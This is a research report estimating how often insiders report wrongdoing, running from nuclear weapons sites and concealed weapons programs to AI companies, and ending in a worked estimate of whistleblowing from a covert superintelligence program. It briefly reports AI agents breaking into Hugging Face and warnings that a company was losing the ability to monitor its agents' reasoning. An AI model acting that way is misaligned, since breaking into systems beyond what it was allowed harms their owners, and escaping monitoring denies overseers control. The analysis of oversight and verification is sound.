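Private contractors run most US nuclear weapons sites for the Department of Energy, which is also their main safety regulator. These sites have several channels for raising concerns, including employee concerns programs outside the normal chain of command. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) drew on visits to three large sites and an analysis of 87 retaliation complaints that contractor employees had filed at ten sites over six years. That is about one and a half complaints per site per year, at sites that mostly employ thousands of people.

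The low number is weak evidence that retaliation is rare. Independent reviews at the sites found problems with the climate for raising concerns. Many of the contractors' own surveys found a more open climate, but some had response rates of only about 5 percent, and contractor officials said this was partly because employees worried about anonymity. The complaint process also discouraged people without lawyers. The department dismissed one complaint as too vague, and when the employee gave more detail on appeal, it rejected the detail as a new account of events.

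The department had issued two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. POGO's *GAO report confirms DOE has failed to protect whistleblowers* describes Sandra Black, who had managed a contractor's employee concerns program and said she suffered retaliation for cooperating with the auditors. Milano (2017) reported that the department later adopted a rule clarifying its power to fine contractors for retaliating against people who raise nuclear safety concerns.

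### Concealed weapons programs

The agencies and sites above are partly secret, but their existence is public. Secret weapons programs are the closest comparisons for programs whose existence or purpose a government conceals. The staff numbers below are outside estimates.

| Program | Staff | Counting from | First detailed disclosure by an insider | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Up to about 60,000 | 1975, when the treaty ban took effect | 1989, to British intelligence | 14 |
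| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona, some 150 with access to the plutonium plant | About 1967, the likely date of the first weapons | 1986, to a newspaper | 19 |
| South African nuclear weapons | About 100 in the early 1980s, 300 by 1989 | 1979, the first complete device | None in public before the government's own announcement in 1993 | 14, by the government |

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then expanded its weapons program behind a civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government said the next year that it suspected a leak, but no senior insider confirmed the program until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected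 to Britain during a trip to France. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. He later wrote that until he toured American sites in late 1991, he had believed the United States had its own secret program. Staff who believed this saw the work as a necessary defense, so they may never have considered reporting it.

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center from 1976 to 1985 and secretly photographed the underground plant that separated plutonium. After he lost his job, he went abroad and gave the photographs to *The Sunday Times*, which published them in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him to Israel, where a court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

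American intelligence had found the Dimona reactor by 1960, and newspapers had reported for years before Vanunu spoke that Israel probably had the bomb. Outsiders can therefore detect a large facility long before an insider explains it. Pasechnik and Vanunu both spoke from abroad, where they were, or believed they were, beyond their employers' reach.

If 150 people had access to Dimona's plutonium plant for 19 years, one disclosure to the press in those 2,850 person-years gives a rough rate of 0.035 percent per person per year. In the federal survey, 0.6 percent of observers told the news media about a wrong from the past year, about 17 times the Dimona rate. But many Israelis with access probably thought the weapons were justified, so the gap reflects both fear and a failure to see any wrong. With only one event, the true rate could also be five times higher or far lower. Dividing by all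 2,700 staff would make the rate 18 times lower, but that would mostly reflect how many people never entered the building. The same calculation is not possible for the Soviet program because nobody outside it knows how many of its staff understood its purpose.

Averaging the years to disclosure would underestimate how long programs stay secret, because those still hidden are missing from the list. Suppose 100 programs each have a 3 percent chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, about 46 would have been exposed, after an average of nine or ten years. Someone who studied only those 46 would expect exposure within a decade, but the average for all 100, if they ran indefinitely, would be 33 years. Programs like South Africa's may be among those missing. The public has a full account of that one only because President de Klerk announced it after the government had dismantled the weapons.

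Intelligence services can also cause an error in the opposite direction by keeping reports secret. The British and American governments kept what Pasechnik told them from the public for several years while they pressed Moscow in private. Other insiders may have told a foreign government about a program that is still officially secret, so the public record probably undercounts reports as well as programs. The size of either error is unknown.

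### Figures for a secret workplace

The rate for managers who took no part in the wrongdoing comes from reversing the 1.5 ceiling used earlier for adding a channel. As before, it should not be combined with an adjustment for employees' expectations.

| Situation | Starting rate | Multiply the odds by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal channel, but managers who took no part in the wrong | 52% (anyone able to act) | 0.67 to 1.0 | 42–52% |
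| Only the wrongdoers could receive an internal report | 1.8–6.2% (outside bodies) | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.8–10% |
| Classified work, with a cleared recipient whom staff know about | 5.1% (inspector general) | 1.0 | 5.1% |
| Concealed work, report to the press is a crime | 0.6% (news media) | 0.06 to 1.0 | 0.04–0.6% |

The low end of the last row comes from Dimona alone. The range extends to 1.0 because that comparison mixes people who were afraid with people who saw nothing wrong. If a program has no honest inside recipient for reports and makes outside reports a crime, the 1.7 should not apply, since that figure is for cases where outside reporting is lawful.

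All four rates apply to people who have seen the wrongdoing and recognized it, so the estimator still has to count those people. An organization chart will overstate the number. A better count includes only people whose jobs require access to the whole program and who would consider it wrong.

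## Conditions for reporting inside AI companies

No published survey gives a reporting rate for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Any estimate has to rely on one informal survey of their staff, the companies' own documents and a few dozen public cases.

The survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger protection. It sent anonymous links for each company through its own network and later invited any AI insider to answer. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

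| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not know of a reporting policy that their company says it has | 55% |
| Had little confidence in their ability to judge risks | About half |
| Were not confident that government would understand or act on a report | 100% |
| Could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers | Over 90% |

The respondents selected themselves, and there were probably few of them. If only 20 people had answered, the unanimous result about government would be compatible with one insider in seven being confident. Self-selection probably affects each question differently. People in touch with AIWI have thought more about reporting than most of their colleagues, so ignorance of policies may be even more common than the table shows. They may also trust authority less, in which case the table overstates distrust.

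AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies. According to AIWI, it covers barriers to speaking up and how staff choose a reporting channel.

### Seeing a wrong and judging it

Koch thinks a few thousand people worldwide work close enough to the most dangerous systems to see problems with controlling them. Even fewer would see any particular wrongdoing. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, said a former OpenAI employee had described often being unable to tell the person next to him what he was working on.

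Employees who notice a problem may not know whether it is wrongdoing. Koch said one leading company had no working monitoring for about three to four weeks after a major release. An engineer who knew about this would have had to decide for herself whether it was wrongdoing or an ordinary breakdown. The multiplier for above-average doubt (0.83) is a reasonable default here, although AIWI's questions about doubt differed from the federal survey's.

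Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, and between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Because the sample includes only well-known whistleblowers, the retaliation figure is not a base rate for AI staff.

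### What insiders expect from a report

Most federal employees in 2010 expected the main oversight bodies to take allegations seriously, while none of AIWI's respondents had confidence in government. Their lack of confidence may have been partly justified, since few agencies employed people who could assess a claim about an advanced AI model. Governments have opened channels for AI staff since then, but nobody has measured whether expectations have improved.

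Some insiders also distrust internal channels. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended training on internal reporting. If this single account is right, an employee at that company could draw suspicion just by finding out how to report.

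These accounts support using the row for employees whose expectations are clearly worse than those of federal staff, where the estimated rate of reporting to anyone able to act is 42 to 52 percent. The evidence is too thin to support a lower estimate.

### Published policies

In mid-2025 AIWI compared six AI developers. All of them said they had internal reporting channels and banned retaliation, but only OpenAI had published its policy, and none published how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. Anthropic later published its policy too. OpenAI then updated its own, according to The Information.

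Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's original policy, published in October 2024, for offering few specific guarantees. The policy also routed reports through the legal team, whose job includes defending the company if the reporter later sues.

Developers' own answers to a questionnaire are a little more encouraging. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least four said they protect people who report in good faith, even if those people aren't certain. The developers differ on whom they protect, and at least one seems to leave out former employees, who have made many of the best-known disclosures about AI companies.

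Ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks measure the wording of the documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 75 percent for a "strong speak-up culture" because the company promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The score does not reflect whether xAI's staff believe the promise. Since studies elsewhere found that formal policies alone change little, a published policy is a reason not to lower an estimate of how likely staff are to report concerns, but it is not a reason to raise one.

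### Contracts and shares

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused and put about $2 million at risk, which AIWI says was 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. In July, insiders also complained that the company's agreements seemed to require them to get permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such contact.

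Company shares lower the expected rate of reporting because employees who report may lose more money. A dismissed AI researcher may lose several years' worth of income at once, whereas a dismissed civil servant loses a salary that she may be able to replace. No study measures how much this reduces reporting.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for an anonymous way to raise risks with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved no illegal act. AIWI names seven of the signatories, including Kokotajlo, and six of the seven had already left their company.

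A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also resigned, published the clause from his 2024 agreement. He said it made no exception for legally protected disclosures and that he had formally raised the issue in September without result. Dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform.

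On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On November 3 a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that existing contracts are unchanged and that new staff still cannot disparage the company while they work there. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

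British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the clause had less legal force than its wording suggests. But such a clause can still silence an employee who doesn't know that or cannot afford to test it in court. Liguori and Kirsch spoke despite the clause, but it may have deterred others.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Their work was connected to a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examine its internal records of the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three researchers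 had worked on the investigation.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), adds that Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

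OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

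The public record is not enough to determine whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers in retaliation or for mishandling information. Their close contact with METR could have given OpenAI a motive to punish them, but it also gave the researchers more opportunities to mishandle information, so the timing fits both explanations. Better evidence would be the written grounds for the dismissals, or evidence of how OpenAI treated people who handled similar information but had raised no concerns.

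Two earlier disputes are equally hard to judge. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Labenz says Aschenbrenner was dismissed for taking security concerns directly to the board. In January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. It said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Researchers cannot calculate a retaliation rate from these cases because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many employees raised concerns and kept their jobs.

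The dismissals could reduce reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues act on what they believe happened. The three researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but nobody has surveyed those colleagues. The case suggests that raising concerns with outside evaluators may be unsafe for safety staff, even when their jobs involve contact with those evaluators.

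### Colleagues, mission and leaks

AI staff are willing to criticize their industry in large groups. Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* reports that nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in March 2026 against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In July, more than 1,200 employees of four companies called for a collective slowdown in AI development. Signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than reporting one's own manager, so these numbers are weak evidence about whistleblowing. They do suggest that many employees would see reckless development as a betrayal of their work.

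Loyalty can also favor management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. They had financial as well as personal reasons to sign, since the value of their shares depended on the company's survival. According to a report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the inquiry that followed the dismissal gave staff no confidential way to share information.

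AIWI's collection of cases gives a rough idea of how often staff go to the press. AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI. With 3,000 insiders, the rate would be 0.5 percent per person per year. But many of the disclosures came from outside the core teams, and with a pool of 30,000 the rate would be 0.05 percent. Both rates may be too low, because one case may involve several sources and AIWI counted only the cases it found.

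Anonymous sources face a growing risk of identification. One of the 16 disclosures was that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to identify employees who had seen leaked information. AIWI compiled its cases from public sources and did not contact the companies. If the report is accurate, someone who leaks a document from such a company has a higher chance of being identified than the federal average of 43 percent.

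### Laws for AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. It also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reports that her company has ignored its own framework can therefore point to a violation of law. Before SB 53 passed, AIWI warned in *Call on AI Companies* that such a report would have no protection unless the company's own policy gave the employee enforceable rights. An older California law covers reports of any legal violation, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) explains.

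The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. The directive does not protect Google DeepMind's London staff, because the UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. They depend on British law, which covers dangers to health and safety as well as illegal acts.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, she can act under existing data security and hacking laws and, from January 1, 2027, under the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents. Workers' protection from retaliation comes from New York's labor law rather than the portal. That law is unusual in covering reports of dangers to the public even when the conduct is legal.

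Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defense bill around December 1. If neither the act nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets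 in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

| Law | Harms it leaves uncovered | Staff it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lawful dangers that threaten 50 or fewer deaths or serious injuries and no more than $1 billion in damage | Contractors, and employees whose work does not involve serious safety risks |
| California's general law | Anything legal | Contractors |
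| EU directive and AI Act | Anything that breaks no EU rule, including most research before release and purely military systems | Most people employed outside the EU |
| New York's labor law | Lawful harms other than dangers to public health or safety | People who work in other states |
| Proposed federal act | Lawful dangers too vague or remote to be "substantial and specific" | Nobody has protection until it passes |

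The California and New York laws protect reports to the government or within the company, so they generally don't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. The EU directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for example if earlier reports have led to no action.

### What a secret state program would change

If the same researchers moved into a secret government program, they could not lawfully give classified details to METR, New York's portal or journalists. They could not sign public letters about the work or explain a resignation. They would also have fewer options after leaving. Three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection founded AI accountability organizations, which would be much harder for someone who could not describe what they had seen.

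State laws such as SB 53 would offer little help to AI researchers in government, because they apply to private developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. A researcher who joined an ordinary civilian agency would therefore gain some protection for reporting dangers that break no law, but one who joined an intelligence agency would depend on the weaker rules for intelligence staff.

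Some obstacles would stay about the same, such as employees not knowing their employer's reporting policy. Researchers who became government employees would no longer face the threat to their shares, but those whose companies ran the program under contract still would, on top of the criminal penalties for disclosure.

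## A worked estimate for a covert AI program

Suppose a group of states agrees to halt research toward artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task), and one of them secretly continues. A hundred of the program's staff know enough to see that the work breaches the treaty. The other states would want to know how likely at least one of them is to report the program within a year, and what to conclude if nobody does.

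### Treaty proposals that rely on insiders

No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted versions of one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call people who provide evidence of violations "a key source of information". Their draft bans retaliation, voids non-disclosure agreements that would block a report, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check a research ban and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. He notes that AI research leaves little physical trace apart from chips and data centers, so inspectors have less to look for than they would with a weapons program. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds contractors and local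 residents to the people who might notice something.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year. This means that states could set one up quickly, but it is not evidence that anyone would use it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count these programs as one of six layers of verification but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. These two factors correspond to the main inputs to the estimate, which are the number of people who could report (*n*) and the chance that each of them does (*p*).

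### The rate for one person

The federal rates for outside reports range from 0.6 percent of observers for the news media to at most 6.2 percent for all outside bodies combined. The higher figure includes reports to law enforcement and the Office of Special Counsel, which a state running a covert program would control. A treaty body abroad would be as remote from most staff as the news media or GAO, which also received reports from 0.6 percent of observers, so 0.6 percent is the most suitable starting rate for one year.

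The table applies each adjustment to the odds. At rates this low, doubling the odds also roughly doubles the probability.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | Measured in the federal survey |
| Seriousness and doubt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 | Partly measured, in a scenario experiment and the federal survey |
| Duty to report | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Judgment: little sign that a duty increases outside reports |
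| Expected response | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.15 | Measured for safety tips after press releases |
| Colleagues and mission | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Judgment: any effect is already in the secrecy row |
| Laws and rewards | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Judgment: the offending state controls its own laws |
| Secrecy | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.0 | Low figure from one disclosure at Dimona, the rest judgment |
| Chance per person per year | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0.86% | |
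| Chance of at least one report from 100 people | 4% | 14% | 58% | 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ |

Most of the multipliers in the low and middle columns are 1.0 to avoid counting the same thing twice. The Dimona rate came from people in a secret program, so it already reflects their fear, loyalty and any doubts they had. The only basis for the middle figure of 0.25 is that it is about the geometric mean of 0.06 and 1.0. In the high column, secrecy adds nothing to what already deters federal employees, and insiders see a grave wrong and a treaty body that acts on reports.

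When a hundred people know, small changes in *p* greatly change the chance of at least one report. That chance is 63 percent if *p* is 1 percent, slightly above the high case, and about 10 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent, slightly below the middle case.

The middle and high columns also assume that all hundred people think the breach is wrong. If only 30 do, because the rest accept that their country needs the program, the middle estimate falls from 14 percent to 4 percent. The low column doesn't need this correction because the Dimona rate is based on everyone with access, whatever they thought of the work.

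### Rates from exposed secrets

The closest published model is in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which tests whether a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes assumed that every participant has the same small chance each year of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident, and estimated that chance from three secrets that came out.

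| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

The first two rates are tiny because Grimes deliberately counted far more people than could have known, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. His figure of 30,000 is the agency's entire staff. If 1,000 people had known about PRISM, his method would give 0.012 percent. If only the 28 agents who did the FBI's discredited hair analysis had known the truth, it would give 0.44 percent. The middle estimate of 0.15 percent falls between that rate and his own FBI figure. Grimes acknowledges that the rates may be too high because he used only exposed secrets.

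His formula also gives a lower answer than 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ when exposure is likely. With 100 people and a rate of 1 percent, it gives 47 percent for the first year instead of 63, because he used the chance of at least one leak in a year in place of the average number of leaks, which is higher. At a rate of 0.15 percent, the two methods differ by only one point.

A second problem arises when the number of insiders changes. In one of Grimes's examples, 5,000 people keep a secret about a single event and gradually die. The chance that the secret has come out peaks at 38 percent after 29 years and then falls, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A reader pointed out the flaw in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and Grimes accepted the point. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he adds up the risk over time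 instead.

The simplest way to do this for the covert program is to count person-years. If 100 people know for three years and 150 know for the next two, that is 600 person-years, and at 0.15 percent per person-year the chance of at least one report is about 60 percent. People who have left the program still count, because they still know about it.

### Why colleagues' decisions are linked

All the figures so far assume that each person decides independently, which is unlikely in a covert program. The same security officers watch everyone, and the same director tells everyone that rival states are cheating too. The state picked them all through one vetting process, probably for loyalty. If a colleague goes to prison for talking, everyone hears about it. Diffusion of responsibility can also affect all of them at once.

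The beta-binomial model is a standard way to allow for this. It assumes that *p* varies between programs, following a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), and that staff within a program decide independently at that program's rate. The average rate and the correlation between any two colleagues' decisions, ρ, determine the curve. With an average of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.1, each person's chance of reporting is below 0.1 percent in about two-thirds of programs and above 1 percent in about one in six.

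The chance of silence can be worked out one person at a time. Let θ = 1/ρ − 1, which is 9 when ρ is 0.1. If the first *k* people have kept silent, the next person reports with probability

*p*θ / (θ + *k*)

The first person has a 1 percent chance of reporting. If the first ten people stay silent, the eleventh has a 0.47 percent chance, and if the first 99 stay silent, the last has a 0.08 percent chance, because each silence makes it more likely that this is one of the leakproof programs. Multiplying the hundred chances of silence gives a 79 percent chance that nobody reports. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 21 percent, compared with 63 percent if the staff decided independently.

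| Correlation between colleagues | Chance of at least one report, 100 people at an average of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 13% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that once one insider has reported, the chance that any given colleague would also report is about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. It also makes extra staff much less useful to a verifier. Raising the number of people who know from 100 to 200 increases the chance of at least one report from 63 to 87 percent if they decide independently, but only from 21 to 25 percent if the correlation is 0.1.

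None of the surveys of observers provides this correlation, so 0.1 is only an illustration. Researchers could estimate it by surveying many observers in each workplace and checking whether silence clusters in some workplaces more than chance would explain. That estimate would probably still be too low for a program whose staff the state had chosen and isolated.

### What silence proves

Suppose other states think there is a 20 percent chance that the program exists, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If nobody reports for a year, they should multiply those odds by *S*, the chance that everyone would have kept silent if the program did exist. In terms of probability, where π is the initial 20 percent:

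P(program | silence) = π*S* / (π*S* + 1 − π)

If the rate is 1 percent and decisions are independent, *S* is 0.37. The odds then fall from 0.25 to about 0.09, which lowers the probability to about 8 percent.

| Chance per person | Decisions | Chance of silence if the program exists | Probability of the program after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Independent | 37% | 8% |
| 1% | Correlation of 0.1 | 79% | 17% |
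| 0.15% | Independent | 86% | 18% |
| 0.15% | Correlation of 0.1 | 97% | 19% |

At the middle rate, a silent year is almost no evidence that a state is complying. A long silence may be better evidence, depending on how correlated the decisions are. After ten silent years at a rate of 0.15 percent, the probability of a covert program falls to 5 percent if decisions are independent. It is still 19 percent if the correlation is 0.1 and the conditions that produce it do not change, because by then other states have mostly learned that any program must be leakproof.

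The formula assumes that nobody reports a program that does not exist. Allowing for false reports barely changes the evidence from silence but greatly weakens the evidence from a report. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of at least one false report in a year when there is no program. If the reporting rate among real insiders is 1 percent and they decide independently, a report raises the probability of a program from 20 to 61 percent. At a rate of 0.15 percent, it raises the probability only to 26 percent. A treaty body would therefore need to judge what a report contains, such as documents or the location of a building, because the fact that someone has reported may be weak evidence on its own.

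Silence is also weaker evidence for newspaper readers than for an intelligence service or a treaty body, because governments may keep a defector's account secret for years, as they did with Pasechnik's. If staff have no safe way to reach the press, an intelligence service or a treaty body, *S* is close to 1 and silence is almost no evidence against a program.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. With all inputs at their middle values, the estimate is 14 percent for 100 people over one year.

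| Input | Range | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Years the program runs | 1 to 10 | 14–78% |
| Secrecy multiplier | 0.06 to 1.0 | 4–45% |
| Number of people who know | 10 to 300 | 1.5–36% |
| Starting rate | 0.4% to 1.8% | 10–37% |
| Correlation | 0.1 to 0 | 3–14% |
| Seriousness and doubt | 0.73 to 1.25 | 10–17% |
| Expected response | 1.0 to 1.15 | 14–16% |

The adjustments with the best evidence change the estimate by only a few points, while the secrecy multiplier, whose only empirical support is a single disclosure, changes it by 41. Time has the widest range, but the treaty's date limits how long a breach can have lasted. The correlation's effect looks small in the table because the middle estimate is already low, but the correlation determines how much extra time or people can raise the chance of a report. With a correlation of 0.1, ten years raise that chance to 6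 percent instead of 78.

An estimate of 100 insiders is low for AI development as companies do it now. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists probably omit people such as data center builders who could notice an undeclared site. At 287 people, the middle estimate rises to 35 percent. But a state could manage with fewer. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model.

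Automation could reduce the number of people who know much further. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group could use AI to develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. If only ten people know, the middle estimate is 1.5 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers.

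### Comparison with concealed weapons programs

At the middle rate, the 150 people with access to Dimona's plutonium plant would have produced about four disclosures over 19 years, but they produced one. South Africa's nuclear program, with perhaps 200 staff on average over 14 years, had no known public disclosure by an insider. Together the two programs had one public disclosure in about 5,650 person-years, or 0.018 percent per person per year. That is half the rate for Dimona alone and about an eighth of the middle estimate. At 0.018 percent, 100 people would have a 2 percent chance of producing a report in one year and a 16 percent chance in ten.

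These cases suggest that the true rate is closer to the low column than to the middle one. The middle column is still worth keeping because neither Israel nor South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built its bombs, so their staff were not watching their leaders break a promise to other states. Their staff also had no international body ready to receive their reports. The Soviet biological program did breach a treaty, but it provides no usable rate.

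### What a channel, asylum or payment could change

An outside channel could make the treaty body more familiar to employees. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building that the verifying side controls, and that all visits last equally long so that a longer one does not expose a whistleblower. A state would leave its covert staff off the visiting list, though colleagues who did visit might know who was missing. If the channel made the treaty body as familiar as Congress is to federal employees, the starting rate would rise from 0.6 to 1.8 percent and the middle estimate from 14 to 37 percent. If it made the body as familiar as an agency's own inspector general, the starting rate would be 5.1 percent and the middle estimate 74 percent. The last figure is a ceiling, because federal employees can lawfully go to an inspector general.

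A weakness of the draft by Scher and colleagues is that its technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A short-notice inspection also needs the agreement of a council on which both countries sit. An insider in an American or Chinese program would know that her own government would read her report and could block the inspection. The draft requires the body to keep her name secret, but with only a hundred possible sources, the contents of her report could identify her.

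Asylum would reduce the fear of prison, which is one part of the secrecy multiplier. If it doubled the odds of reporting, the middle estimate would rise to 26 percent, and if it removed the whole effect of secrecy, to 45 percent. Both figures are guesses. There are American precedents. A 1949 law let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But a state can forbid covert staff to travel or prevent their children from leaving, and Vanunu was not safe even after he left Israel. Asylum also gives people who think the program is right no reason to report it.

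Scher suggests payments modeled on the SEC's reward program, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty breach might produce no penalty to share, so states would have to pay from their own fund. Even the highest multiplier from the False Claims Act, 2.8, would raise the middle estimate only to 34 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, since Beri and Baker found that at least 87 percent of the notable whistleblowers in their sample reported for apparently moral reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that payments could also strain diplomatic relations, because governments may see them as paying citizens to defect. Baker and colleagues would limit false reports by paying only when someone else can confirm the allegation.

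Combining a channel as familiar as Congress, asylum that doubles the odds, and the largest reward gives 92 percent if their effects multiply. No study has tested this combination, and the three measures would probably persuade many of the same people.

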